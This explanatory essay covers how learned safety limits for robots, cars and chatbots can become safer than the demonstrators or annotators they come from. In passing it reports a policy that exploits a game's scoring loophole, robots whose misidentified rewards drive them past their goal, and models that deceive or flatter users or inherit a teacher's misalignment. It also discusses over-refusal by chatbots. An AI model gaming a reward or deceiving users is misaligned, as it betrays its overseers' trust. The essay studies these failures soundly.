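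Under the tenth principle, if a developer uses data from human drivers to show that a car is safe, those drivers should be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. The wording concerns evidence of safety, however, so it may not restrict the data a company uses for training.

None of these principles has taken effect. According to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, the consultation was to close on September 9 and the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027. The government can't authorize any vehicle under the Act until Parliament approves the statement.

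International rules use the same imaginary driver. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Such a system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that the regulation offers a way to decide what is preventable by simulating a skilled and attentive driver in the same situation. If the simulated driver also crashes, the collision counts as unpreventable.

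The standard therefore depends on details of the simulation. Suppose another car cuts in 15 meters ahead, moving 10 m/s more slowly. A driver who brakes at 6 m/s² gets 8.3 meters closer before the speeds match, plus 10 meters for every second of delay before braking. The total is 18.3 meters with a one-second delay, so the cars collide, but only 13.3 meters with a half-second delay, so they don't. The same crash is excusable if the simulated driver takes a second to brake, but a failure if the driver takes half a second. European Commission researchers compare such models in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, and fewer crashes count as unpreventable when the simulated driver anticipates trouble.

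On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules require these vehicles to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). A week before the vote, the Department for Transport expected the rules to come into force in early 2027. Regulation 157 remains separate, although GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under the new rules.

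### Waymo's model drivers

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes one of Waymo's software models of a careful driver, called NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Waymo based its reaction times and maneuvers on human data, but NIEON never looks away from the road. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no real driver performs at this level, because everyone sometimes adjusts the controls or reaches for something. NIEON also has an advantage in choosing what to do, because the simulation tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever has the best outcome.

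In simulated reconstructions of real fatal crashes, NIEON replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo requires its cars to do at least about as well as NIEON across groups of similar situations, but not in every individual situation.

This standard is demanding for emergencies that other people cause, but it doesn't cover dangers the car creates itself, for instance by rolling through a stop sign. An attentive driver can also be impatient, so a model of attention and reflexes leaves out much of a driver's attitude to risk.

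Waymo (2026) says that the newer model, ReD (short for Reference Driver), can also anticipate conflicts and avoid getting into them, and presents it as a benchmark for careful, competent driving. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind it. The simulated driver is designed to favor plans that keep up its speed, stay in its lane, keep a safe margin, and avoid collisions and harsh braking or steering. It continually predicts what other vehicles might do, and replans once enough evidence has built up that the current plan is going badly.

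The weights on those preferences amount to a risk attitude. Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters by hand until it behaved like human drivers in two kinds of emergency, then tested it successfully on a third. This supports the claim that the model is realistic, but to call it careful as well, Waymo has to assume that the people in those studies drove as carefully as society should expect. That assumption is plausible for alertness, since people in a driving experiment are probably sober and watching the road, but less obvious for the speed and distance they considered comfortable.

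Waymo also compares its cars with average human drivers. *From the road* (2026) reports that over more than 220 million miles, the cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. If careful drivers have half as many such crashes as average ones, Waymo's cars would still have fewer. Crash rates measure how much harm occurs, while comparison with a model driver can show that a particular crash was avoidable.

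### Whose standard should a refusal follow?

Chatbot developers face the same choice with less law to guide them. Suppose someone asks how to locate a phone. Most people who ask have lost their own phone or are worried about a child, but a few want to track a former partner. Annotators would disagree about this request, as they do about many others, and the developer could follow any of four groups.

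Following the majority's judgment gives everyone an equal say and prevents one annotator's unusual fears from deciding what millions of users can read. But most people have never had a stalker and may not notice the danger, and their mistake would harm people who have had one.

A learned limit could follow the most cautious group. People who have been stalked may know something that others don't, and they are the ones at risk. A refusal usually just delays the user, while a stalker who finds a victim can do irreversible harm. But if every group has a veto, ten groups that each object to a different 3% of requests would together block 30%, including requests from parents looking for a missing child.

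Specialists in domestic violence know how abusers track phones, and whether a chatbot's answer would add much to what a search engine provides. The *Hooper* court likewise relied on facts about radios rather than the habits of tug owners. But knowing the odds isn't enough to decide how many people should be refused help finding a lost phone to protect one person from a stalker. Experts may also be too cautious, because people will blame them for a harmful answer but rarely for a refusal that leaves users without help.

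A learned limit could follow each user's own risk tolerance. Adults often know their circumstances better than any annotator, and a climber who asks about a dangerous route is choosing what Starr calls a voluntary risk. A chatbot that refuses treats the climber like a child. But in the phone example, this standard would let the stalker set the victim's level of risk. A user in a crisis may also ask for something they would not want a week later.

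Each group is best placed to answer part of the question. Experts should estimate how likely the harm is and how much a reply would contribute to it. The user's own risk tolerance should usually decide when the harm would fall mainly on a user who understands it. If others would bear the harm, they have a stronger claim than the majority to say how bad it is, but they can't have a veto, because other people need the answer. Someone still has to weigh the harm against that need. A developer could at least say who made that judgment, and might find a reply that helps most users without helping the stalker much, such as instructions that work only for a phone registered to the user's own account.

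### What "safer" means

A learned limit is safer than the behavior it came from if it leads to less expected harm at the same exposure. Expected harm is the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its severity, added up:

H = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

Exposure is the amount of work people ask the system to do under the same conditions, such as the same deliveries, journeys or mix of requests. It must not be measured by the number of hazards the system enters. If the delivery company counted injuries per trip through the alley, a robot that used the alley half as often would look no safer, although it would injure half as many people.

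A limit can reduce total injuries while putting some people at greater risk. Suppose a new limit cuts injuries among a car's passengers from ten to four but raises them among cyclists from two to five. Total injuries fall by three, but cycling becomes more dangerous. Anyone who claims that a limit is safer should therefore say who gains protection and whether anyone loses it.

It should also state how much the limit reduces the robot's usefulness, since a robot could avoid injuring anyone on the street by never leaving the warehouse. If the alley saved the warehouse workers three minutes on each of 10,000 passages, a robot that never used it would prevent one injury among the people behind the doors and add 500 hours of delivery time.

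## Getting safer limits out of the same data

A learner can sometimes become safer than its teachers without new information about danger, but only if the data already contains the safer answer and there is a way to pick it out. The learner can do this with a vote, a ranking of past runs, a method for telling demonstrators apart, or knowledge it acquired before it saw any safety examples.

### When mistakes cancel out

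Suppose each of five annotators misses 20% of the hazards in a set of chatbot replies. Suppose also that their misses are independent, so one annotator's miss makes another's no more likely. A majority vote misses a hazard only if at least three of the five do:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.06

The majority misses about 6% of hazards, less than a third of what each annotator misses. With 25 annotators, the majority misses about 0.04%. A model that learns from the majority's labels could therefore spot hazards much better than any single annotator.

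Now suppose half of each annotator's misses are hazards that all five miss. That is 10% of all hazards, and no vote can catch them. On the other 90%, each annotator independently misses one hazard in nine, and the majority misses about 1.2%. The total is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.012 ≈ 0.11

Each annotator is as good as before, but the majority now misses 11% of hazards instead of 6%, and adding annotators never brings that below 10%. A stricter rule that labels a reply unsafe after a single objection doesn't help either, because nobody objects to the hazards that everybody misses.

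Voting can also make things worse. If each annotator has a 60% chance of missing a subtle hazard, a majority vote of five misses it 68% of the time.

Training can produce this kind of vote without anyone organizing one. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on the text of human chess games without giving them the rules. They trained three networks, each only on games by players rated up to a certain level: 1000, 1300 or 1500. (A player rated 1500 can expect to score about 95% against one rated 1000.) Each network learned how often people choose each move in a given position. If a network picks moves in the same proportions, it repeats the players' blunders at the same rate, and Zhang and colleagues prove that such a network can't outperform the best player it learned from.

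The result changes at a low "temperature", a setting that makes the network choose its most probable move almost every time. It then plays the move most people would have played, so it avoids blunders that only a few of them would make. At this setting, the networks that had learned from players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The lower temperature raised the weaker network's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Accidents also often come from occasional lapses, which is a reason to hope that the same method would work for safety.

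The third network did not surpass the players whose games it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that those games were too similar, and they did find less variety in the stronger players' moves. They also stress that the effect only removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

Suppose workers should slow their carts at every back door in the alley, and on each pass they remember to do so 80% of the time. A robot that always copies their most common action will slow down at every door, so it is safer than any of them. If the workers slow down only 40% of the time, the same rule makes the robot worse than the average worker, because it passes every door at full speed while they do so 60% of the time. An algorithm that sets its budget to the demonstrators' average cost avoids making the robot worse than the average worker, but it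 also gives up the chance to make it safer, because it counts their lapses as permitted.

### Who knows what

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this cancelling of errors "skill denoising". They tested it by training a small language model on text from simulated experts, who held correct beliefs about some invented facts and random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each got 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

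This was possible because the false beliefs were spread across many wrong answers, so the correct answer still got more votes than any wrong one. But a safety label usually has only two values, so if 80 out of 100 annotators misjudge a reply, all 80 give it the same wrong label.

Abreu and colleagues add that people who know little about a subject often share misconceptions, so denoising may fail. They describe two other ways in which a model can outperform its sources. In "skill selection", the model learns each subject mainly from people who understand it, because those people write about it most. For two experts a and b, a model that reproduces its sources in proportion can outperform both only if

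E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here r is the quality of each expert's answers to a question, and g is each expert's share of the training examples on that question. The product is positive when the expert who knows more also contributes more. In the tests, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

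A developer who assigns labeling work at random loses this advantage. The specialist in domestic violence and the annotator who has never thought about stalking then label the same number of questions about phone tracking, so g_a − g_b is zero and so is the product. Sending those questions to the specialist would restore the advantage, but the developer has to know in advance who understands which danger.

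In "skill generalization", the model combines facts held by different experts. One annotator may know that a certain cleaner contains bleach, and another that bleach and ammonia give off a toxic gas. A model that learns both facts could recognize a dangerous mixture that neither annotator would have flagged. Skill generalization is harder to achieve. Abreu and colleagues' model correctly answered 34% of questions that required facts from two experts, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on simple word associations. The model answered more than 60% correctly when it could write out the intermediate step.

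When the annotators are language models, they share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. One pair with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when both were wrong, so a developer can't expect to solve the problem by choosing more accurate ones.

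In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of multiple-choice questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model chose the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote often missed it because the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A developer could use the best model instead, but would need an answer key to identify it.

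### Going beyond the best run

Unlike a vote, ranking can produce behavior that no demonstrator ever showed, because a learner that works out what makes one run better than another can extrapolate beyond the best one.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method of this kind called T-REX:

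1. Someone ranks the recorded runs from worst to best.
2. The algorithm cuts pairs of runs into short pieces, and treats a piece from the better run as better than one from the worse run.
3. A neural network learns to score each moment so that better pieces get higher totals. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with a total score in place of the score of a reply.
4. A new policy practices until it earns as high a score as it can.

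The new policy outperformed the best demonstration on seven of eight Atari video games. In Breakout it scored 221 points, compared with 32. But it scored zero in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Pong it learned to play long games without a clear winner, although it still lost by less than the demonstrators had.

In these tests the rankings came from the true scores. When Brown and colleagues instead asked online workers to compare the runs, the most common of six answers was correct for between 63% and 88% of the pairs, depending on the game. The errors that remained after combining six answers suggest that many mistakes were shared or that people were often guessing. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrations in five of the eight games.

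They also tried ranking runs without any judgments. They took a program that was still learning and ordered its runs by date, assuming that later runs were better, and often got comparable results. This assumption would be dangerous in a workplace where standards have slipped. If the workers gradually stopped slowing down at doors, the learner would treat the change as an improvement and might take it further.

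*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) automates the ranking in another way. Its method, D-REX, first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, then makes it act at random some of the time. D-REX gives runs with more random actions a lower rank. The resulting policies outperformed the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, though in one of these, the game Q\*bert, the policy did so by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

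Random actions can expose a hazard that no demonstrator ran into. In a game with enemy submarines, D-REX learned a large penalty for an imminent collision. A simulated delivery robot that steers at random near the canal would fall in more often than a careful one, so D-REX could learn to avoid the water without anyone labeling it as a hazard.

However, D-REX may learn that a bad habit is good if the habit is consistent. If a car in the recordings always tailgates, random braking will sometimes make it drop back. Tailgating is then most common in the runs with the least randomness, which D-REX ranks highest. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) likewise warns that more noise may not always mean worse performance in complex tasks.

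### When the ranking leaves out a danger

Suppose a manager ranks three robot runs through the alley by speed. The slowest run passed the doors at 1.5 meters, the next at 1 meter and the fastest at half a meter. T-REX may learn that passing closer is better and produce a policy that passes within half a meter, making it faster but also more dangerous than any of the demonstrations. A robot that copied these runs would have kept at least half a meter away. If the manager ranked the safest run first, the same algorithm might learn to keep two meters away, which would be safer than any demonstration.

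D-REX comes with a condition under which the new policy is guaranteed to outperform the demonstrators:

J\* − J_D > e + 2ε / (1 − γ)

J\* is the most true reward that any policy could earn, and J_D is what the demonstrators earned. The term e measures how far the new policy's behavior is from the best policy's, ε is the largest error in the learned reward at any single state, and γ is the discount factor. The gap between J\* and J_D must therefore be larger than the loss that errors in the learned reward could cause. If γ is 0.99 and the learned reward is never off by more than 0.01, the last term is 2. If the learned reward omits a penalty of 100 for plunging into the canal, the term is 20,000, and the condition is practically impossible to meet even if the reward is accurate everywhere else.

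A correct ranking isn't always enough either. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, gave an algorithm more than 52,000 correct comparisons between runs of simulated robots. They checked how well the learned reward predicted comparisons it had not seen, and then how often a robot that practiced with it succeeded at the task:

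| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the feeding runs, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The algorithm learned that moving the spoon further in that direction was good, when it should have learned that being close to the mouth was good. Under both rules, the same movement is good until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the learned reward kept rising as the spoon went past it and behind the patient's head. The learned reward also scored the bad policies higher than the good ones in all three tasks, so more practice would not have fixed the bad policies.

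Tien and colleagues found that hiding irrelevant measurements from the algorithm, such as the speed of the robot's joints in the reaching task, made the policies for that task much better. But someone has to know which measurements are irrelevant. Brown and colleagues also relied on outside knowledge in T-REX's robot tests, where they added a standard penalty for using too much force at the joints. This penalty, which they describe as a "safety prior", came from engineers rather than from the ranked runs.

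### Whose constraint to keep

A learner could also distinguish careful demonstrators from careless ones and follow only the former. One driver may stop at every stop sign but tailgate, while another keeps a good distance but rolls through stop signs. A robot that copies the better habit from each would be safer than both.

Some methods sort unlabeled recordings by demonstrator. Liu and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Qiao and others that learns a separate constraint for each kind of demonstrator it identifies. Shah and colleagues instead assume that all demonstrators obey the same hard constraint and differ only in their preferences. Their method, MOCI, starts with a guess about which demonstrators share the same preferences. It estimates each group's preferences from the recordings assigned to it, uses the estimates to improve the grouping, and repeats. It forbids unvisited places in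 much the same way as Scobee and Sastry's method.

MOCI was tested on small grids with 20 simulated runs, half by an expert who liked grass and half by one who liked rocks. Neither expert entered the water. MOCI recovered both preferences and correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some harmless squares that neither expert had a reason to visit. Its error in locating the constraint was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods.

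Telling the experts apart probably contributed little to that improvement. When Shah and colleagues set MOCI to assume only one kind of expert, the error was only about 0.027, compared with 0.023 when it allowed for two. The larger gain may come from learning the experts' preferences, which one of the older methods takes as given. MOCI also requires the number of kinds of expert to be set in advance.

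MOCI's assumption that everyone shares the same constraint is a bigger problem for safety. If nine workers never enter the alley and a tenth always does, MOCI can't forbid the alley, because the tenth worker has been there. A method that learns separate constraints could detect that one group avoids the alley and the other doesn't. The company would then have to decide which group's limit the robot should follow.

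The learning algorithm could follow the larger group, which would keep the robot out of the alley here but send it in if the numbers were reversed. It could forbid whatever any group avoids, but people avoid places for many reasons, and one worker's preference for rocks would keep the robot off the grass. Or it could follow the group that injures fewer people. But most workers injure nobody even in a thousand passages through the alley, so the records would probably show no injuries for either group and faster deliveries for one.

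*Imitating the Imperfect* proposes inferring how expert each demonstrator is, but this method may not identify the safer ones. If it judges expertise by how well people do the task, it could rate a driver who saves time by tailgating as more expert. Choosing among drivers also can't remove a habit they all share, as with the cars that learned from people who roll through stop signs.

### A stronger student with weaker teachers

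In all these cases the learner has little information about danger beyond what its teachers show it. A large language model, however, has already been trained on chemistry textbooks and accident reports before any annotator labels a reply. If the annotators don't know that two cleaning products are dangerous together, the model may have learned it from those texts. Training on the annotators' labels could then teach the model to use what it already learned to flag dangerous replies, or it could teach the model to flag whatever these annotators would flag.

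Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by using a small model as the teacher. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. They measured success by the share of the gap that the student recovered:

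(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when it learned from a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. Adding a term that encouraged the student to be confident in its own answers raised the share of the gap recovered to nearly 80%.

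Results were much worse for predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer, the task closest to training a refusal model. Burns and colleagues also warned that human errors may be easier to copy than a small model's. Advanced models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they can probably predict well how people think and where they go wrong.

Later theory helps explain when the student improves. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarizes earlier work in one inequality:

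student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

Misfit is how much the student's answers differ from the teacher's labels, and ε is a remainder term. A student that copies every label has no misfit, so the inequality doesn't guarantee any improvement. The student gains by not fitting some of the labels, but this holds only under assumptions, which often include that the student can produce the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) therefore advises against training the student for too long, because the student eventually starts to fit the teacher's mistakes.

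The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one example, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A student may filter out many of the random slips tired annotators make, because they follow no pattern, but it will probably adopt a consistent belief that a friendly tone makes a reply safe, because that is easy to learn. The proofs cover only learners whose output is a linear function of the labels, which excludes most full training of language models.

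Experiments on safety itself give mixed results. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) reports that fairness and robustness to unusual or hostile inputs can pass from a weak model to a strong one, but that privacy did not. The transfer improved significantly when the training of both models explicitly encouraged these properties, so it did not come from the labels alone. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns that a strong model can also pick up a weak model's misalignment, but does not test this.

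A safe teacher may also be harder to learn from. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), students learned to fly a simulated drone or act as office software agents. In both settings, they imitated safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on the tasks they trained on, but had considerably more trouble imitating the safe teacher on new tasks. A student that is more capable than its teacher could therefore still be less safe on tasks it hasn't trained on.

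AI systems have recently become much better at finding ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents look for ways to teach a small model people's preferences between chatbot replies, using an even smaller model as the teacher. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct labels. The agents recovered 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

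The agents could test as many attempts as they liked, and each was scored against correct answers that the agents never saw. They could still use the scores to decide which methods to keep. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on a much larger model with Anthropic's production data, it improved the result by only half a point, which could have been chance.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a more direct test on safety. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to avoid ten known failures, such as deceiving users or flattering them. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored close to the released model on those ten. This is strong evidence that AI can fix failures people have already identified and can measure, but it doesn't show that the same approach would find new ones.

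A developer can look for unknown failures by investigating where many teachers disagree, but Li and Cai prove that even with unlimited unlabeled examples, disagreements reveal only how the teachers' errors differ, not the error they have in common. They construct two situations in which the truth differs but each of two teachers gives the same labels in both. The student should rely more on the first teacher in one situation and on the second in the other, and needs some correct labels to tell which situation it is in. The number required depends on how many teachers the developer is choosing among rather than on the size of the student's internal representation, so it may be manageable. But those labels have to come from someone who recognizes the danger, or from a record of what happened when nobody recognized it.

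## Adding what the behavior does not contain

Developers can make a learned limit safer by adding something the recorded behavior lacks, such as caution about unfamiliar situations, evidence of harm, a definition of failure or a written rule. Someone has to decide how cautious to be, what counts as harm or failure, or what the rule permits, so each addition brings in that person's risk tolerance.

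### Permitting only mixtures of past behavior

A learner can stay close to the demonstrations by treating everything else as unsafe. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this without needing to know what the demonstrators wanted. It describes each demonstrator by the expected totals per run of features such as speed, position and crashes, and assumes that the true cost is a weighted sum of these features. The learner may use any policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals.

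If demonstrator i has an expected cost of Jᵢ and a weight of wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the mixture costs

J = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + w₃J₃ + … ≤ the largest Jᵢ

If every demonstrator stays within the true budget, every mixture of their policies does too. Lindner and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe.

The same sum lets the learner copy an unsafe demonstrator. If nine workers never enter the alley and a tenth always does, the learner can put all the weight on the tenth, and it will if the alley earns more reward. The learner is therefore only guaranteed to be as safe as the riskiest demonstrator. Kim and colleagues' default budget at least holds the robot to the demonstrators' average.

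In simulated grids and at a simulated road junction, the method consistently produced safe policies. Methods that instead learned a reward penalty often broke the limits, especially on speed and distance to other cars. In one test, the method learned from cars that turned left or right at the junction, and its own car then had to drive straight on. It needed about 200 demonstrations to do well. When it couldn't find a permitted policy, the car stood still before the junction.

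Kim and colleagues object that a learner that only replays earlier behavior can't generalize meaningfully and may do very badly at a new task. The junction test suggests that the method is sometimes more flexible, because it permits new behavior whose feature totals match a mixture of the old totals. But this flexibility makes the choice of features critical. Suppose people walk around a pillar, half of them passing one meter to its left and the other half one meter to its right, and the only feature is their average sideways position. An equal mixture of the two routes averages zero, and so does a route straight into the pillar. The designers would have to add a feature for hitting things to rule out that route. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) describes the method as unsuitable for its own test environments because the method relies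 on average features.

### Caution where the data are thin

Other methods allow new behavior but become stricter when they have little evidence about it. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose how confident to be that the learned limit is strict enough. In the paper's example, the algorithm estimates the share of people who would judge a driver's lane change safe, then uses a lower figure that the true share exceeds with the chosen confidence.

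Suppose a neural network compares a lane change with the demonstrations and produces evidence equivalent to nine votes for "safe" and one for "unsafe". The share of "safe" votes is 0.9, but at 90% confidence the algorithm uses only 0.69. With 90 votes to ten, the share is still 0.9, but the algorithm uses 0.85. More demonstrations therefore loosen the limit, and a developer who finds the robot too cautious can collect more of them or lower the required confidence.

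At 70% confidence, robots broke the true limit in fewer than 30% of runs in four of five simulated tasks. In another test, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. A 30% chance that the learned limit is too loose does not imply violations in fewer than 30% of runs, because the robot may break the true limit in every run or in none. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless treat violations in fewer than 30% of runs as what 70% confidence should deliver. The "true limit" is also the one that the demonstrators are assumed to follow while doing the task as well as possible. If they all tailgate, a limit at least as strict as theirs may still allow tailgating.

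Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, deal with bad luck as well as missing data. For bad luck, they limit the cost's CVaR, which is its average over the worst outcomes, instead of its overall average. This distinguishes the two robots that both met a budget of 1 per run. One spent a second on the canal's edge every run, and the other fell in once in a hundred runs at a cost of 100. Over the worst quarter of runs, the first robot's cost still averages 1, but the second's averages 4.

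To fill gaps in the data, Xu and Liu generate artificial runs that resemble the recorded ones. This makes the algorithm less likely to forbid harmless places that no demonstrator visited. But the artificial runs come from the same recordings, so they can't reveal a hazard that the demonstrators never met.

Xu and Liu tested the method on three grids where 1% of the robot's actions were random. The robot broke the limit in 13%, 9% and 34% of runs, compared with 33%, 19% and 45% for the best of four older methods on each grid. They acknowledge that the method lacks a rigorous theory, so it comes with no guarantee relative to the demonstrators. They also found that CVaR sometimes made the robot too cautious to earn much reward. Engineers choose how many of the worst outcomes CVaR averages over, and in doing so they choose the robot's risk attitude.

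### An agent that asks a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that can ask a mentor to act in its place. The agent has many models of how the world might work, and gives each a probability based on what it has seen. At every step:

1. It takes the most probable models until together they cover a share β of the probability, for example 95%.
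2. It works out how much reward each plan would earn under the worst of these models, and picks the plan that does best.
3. It calls the mentor if a random guess from its beliefs suggests that the mentor would do much better, or if every plan might earn nothing.

Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, provided the agent's models are rich enough to detect it. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

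(1 − β) / w

Here w is the probability that the agent initially gave to a model in which the world is exactly like the real one until E happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. Until E happens, the agent can't distinguish this world from the real one by observation, so it keeps considering the model if β is high enough. Causing E would then be worth nothing in the worst case, so the agent does something else or calls the mentor. Nobody has to describe E in advance or even recognize it as a catastrophe.

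The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of at least 99.999999%. The guarantee also doesn't prevent the mentor from causing E. Cohen and Hutter have no practical algorithm for this agent except with very simple sets of models, and their results on reward and asking for help hold only in the long run.

A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never do anything that the mentor would never do, but it may do some things more often than the mentor does. In Cohen and Hutter's example, a mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much. In the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however high β is. This is welcome if heads is harmless, but if heads stands for a shortcut through an alley that the mentor takes on one trip in ten, the agent may take it more often and injure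 more people.

A method that adds caution where there is little data adds almost none in the alley, because the workers have gone through it 100,000 times. The promise about unprecedented events doesn't cover the next injury there, because one has already happened. More recordings can even make matters worse. In the lane-change example, ten times as much evidence of the same kind raised the algorithm's figure from 0.69 to 0.85, and more recordings of a bad habit would have the same effect.

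### Learning from harm

The most direct evidence about a familiar danger is a record of the harm it has caused. Suppose the delivery company had kept the recordings of the ten workers who injured someone. Its data would show ten injuries in 100,000 passages, and it could be 95% confident that the true rate is between about 5 and 18 per 100,000. Without those recordings, it was 95% confident that the rate was below 3.3 per 100,000.

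Accident records only help once accidents have happened, and somebody decides which ones to record. If the company logs an injury only when the victim goes to hospital, the robot will treat bruises as harmless.

A supervisor who watches the robot and takes over when it seems unsafe can provide evidence before anyone gets hurt. Liu and colleagues describe growing research on learning from such interventions. They note that people can only demonstrate a task on systems they can operate themselves, and that interventions help overcome this limit.

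But an intervention shows when the supervisor became worried, which may not be when the robot became unsafe. One supervisor may stop the robot two meters from the canal and another half a meter from it. The robot stays out of the water both times, so neither recording shows whether it would have fallen in without the intervention. If a supervisor wants the robot to stay two meters away but takes half a second to react, a robot moving toward the water at two meters per second will be one meter from it when the supervisor stops it. An algorithm that treats the stopping point as the limit will learn one meter instead of two.

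Supervisors also overlook things, and an algorithm may count each moment without an intervention as approval. Cohen and Hutter add that people may not recognize a dangerous sequence of actions when a machine carries it out, even if they would never do the same by accident.

When the harm is minor, researchers can cause it on purpose. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a robot arm to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling them, using data that included 150 demonstrations in which the candy spilled. Researchers can stage thousands of injuries to pedestrians only in a simulator, where programmers decide how often people step out of doors and whether they can hear an electric motor. If the programmers overlook the same dangers as the workers, the simulator will omit those dangers too.

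Developers can also ask for the demonstrations they would learn the most from. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) uses a statistical model that estimates where the limit lies and how uncertain each part of the estimate is. The algorithm finds the most uncertain point on a plausible boundary, then picks a start and a goal so that the best route between them should touch the boundary at that point. The demonstrator shows a route between them, and the algorithm updates its estimate and chooses the next pair. In tests on a simulated ground robot, a simulated drone and a real robot arm, this method located the hidden limits more accurately than demonstrations with random starts and goals.

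The method suits dangerous settings because the demonstrator never has to break the limit, but this also means it learns where demonstrators stop rather than where harm begins. If the algorithm prompts a worker to push a cart past a back door and the worker passes at half a meter, it assigns a higher probability to half a meter being the limit, even though it has no new evidence that this distance is safe.

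### Computing the limit from a definition of failure

People can often recognize a failure even if they can't say how to avoid it, and Nakamura and colleagues relied only on that ability. They labeled camera images according to whether any candy had spilled, and trained a classifier ℓ that is negative for a failure and positive otherwise. They also trained a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. Most of its training data came from random movements, so the robot could learn what it was physically able to do without experts showing it how to recover.

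Nakamura and colleagues then computed which situations lead to failure. Leaving out chance and a technical discount, the rule is

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), the largest V(z′) that any action can reach }

Here z is the world model's compressed representation of the current situation, and z′ is its representation of the next one. V is the safety score from earlier filters, and the rule sets it to the lowest ℓ on the best path still available. If a robot is still on the bank, with ℓ = 1, but every action leads into the canal, where ℓ = −1, then V = −1 and the robot is in the backward reachable tube. The filter finds this without using anyone else's driving as a guide, so it doesn't inherit a nervous driver's early braking or a skilled driver's late braking.

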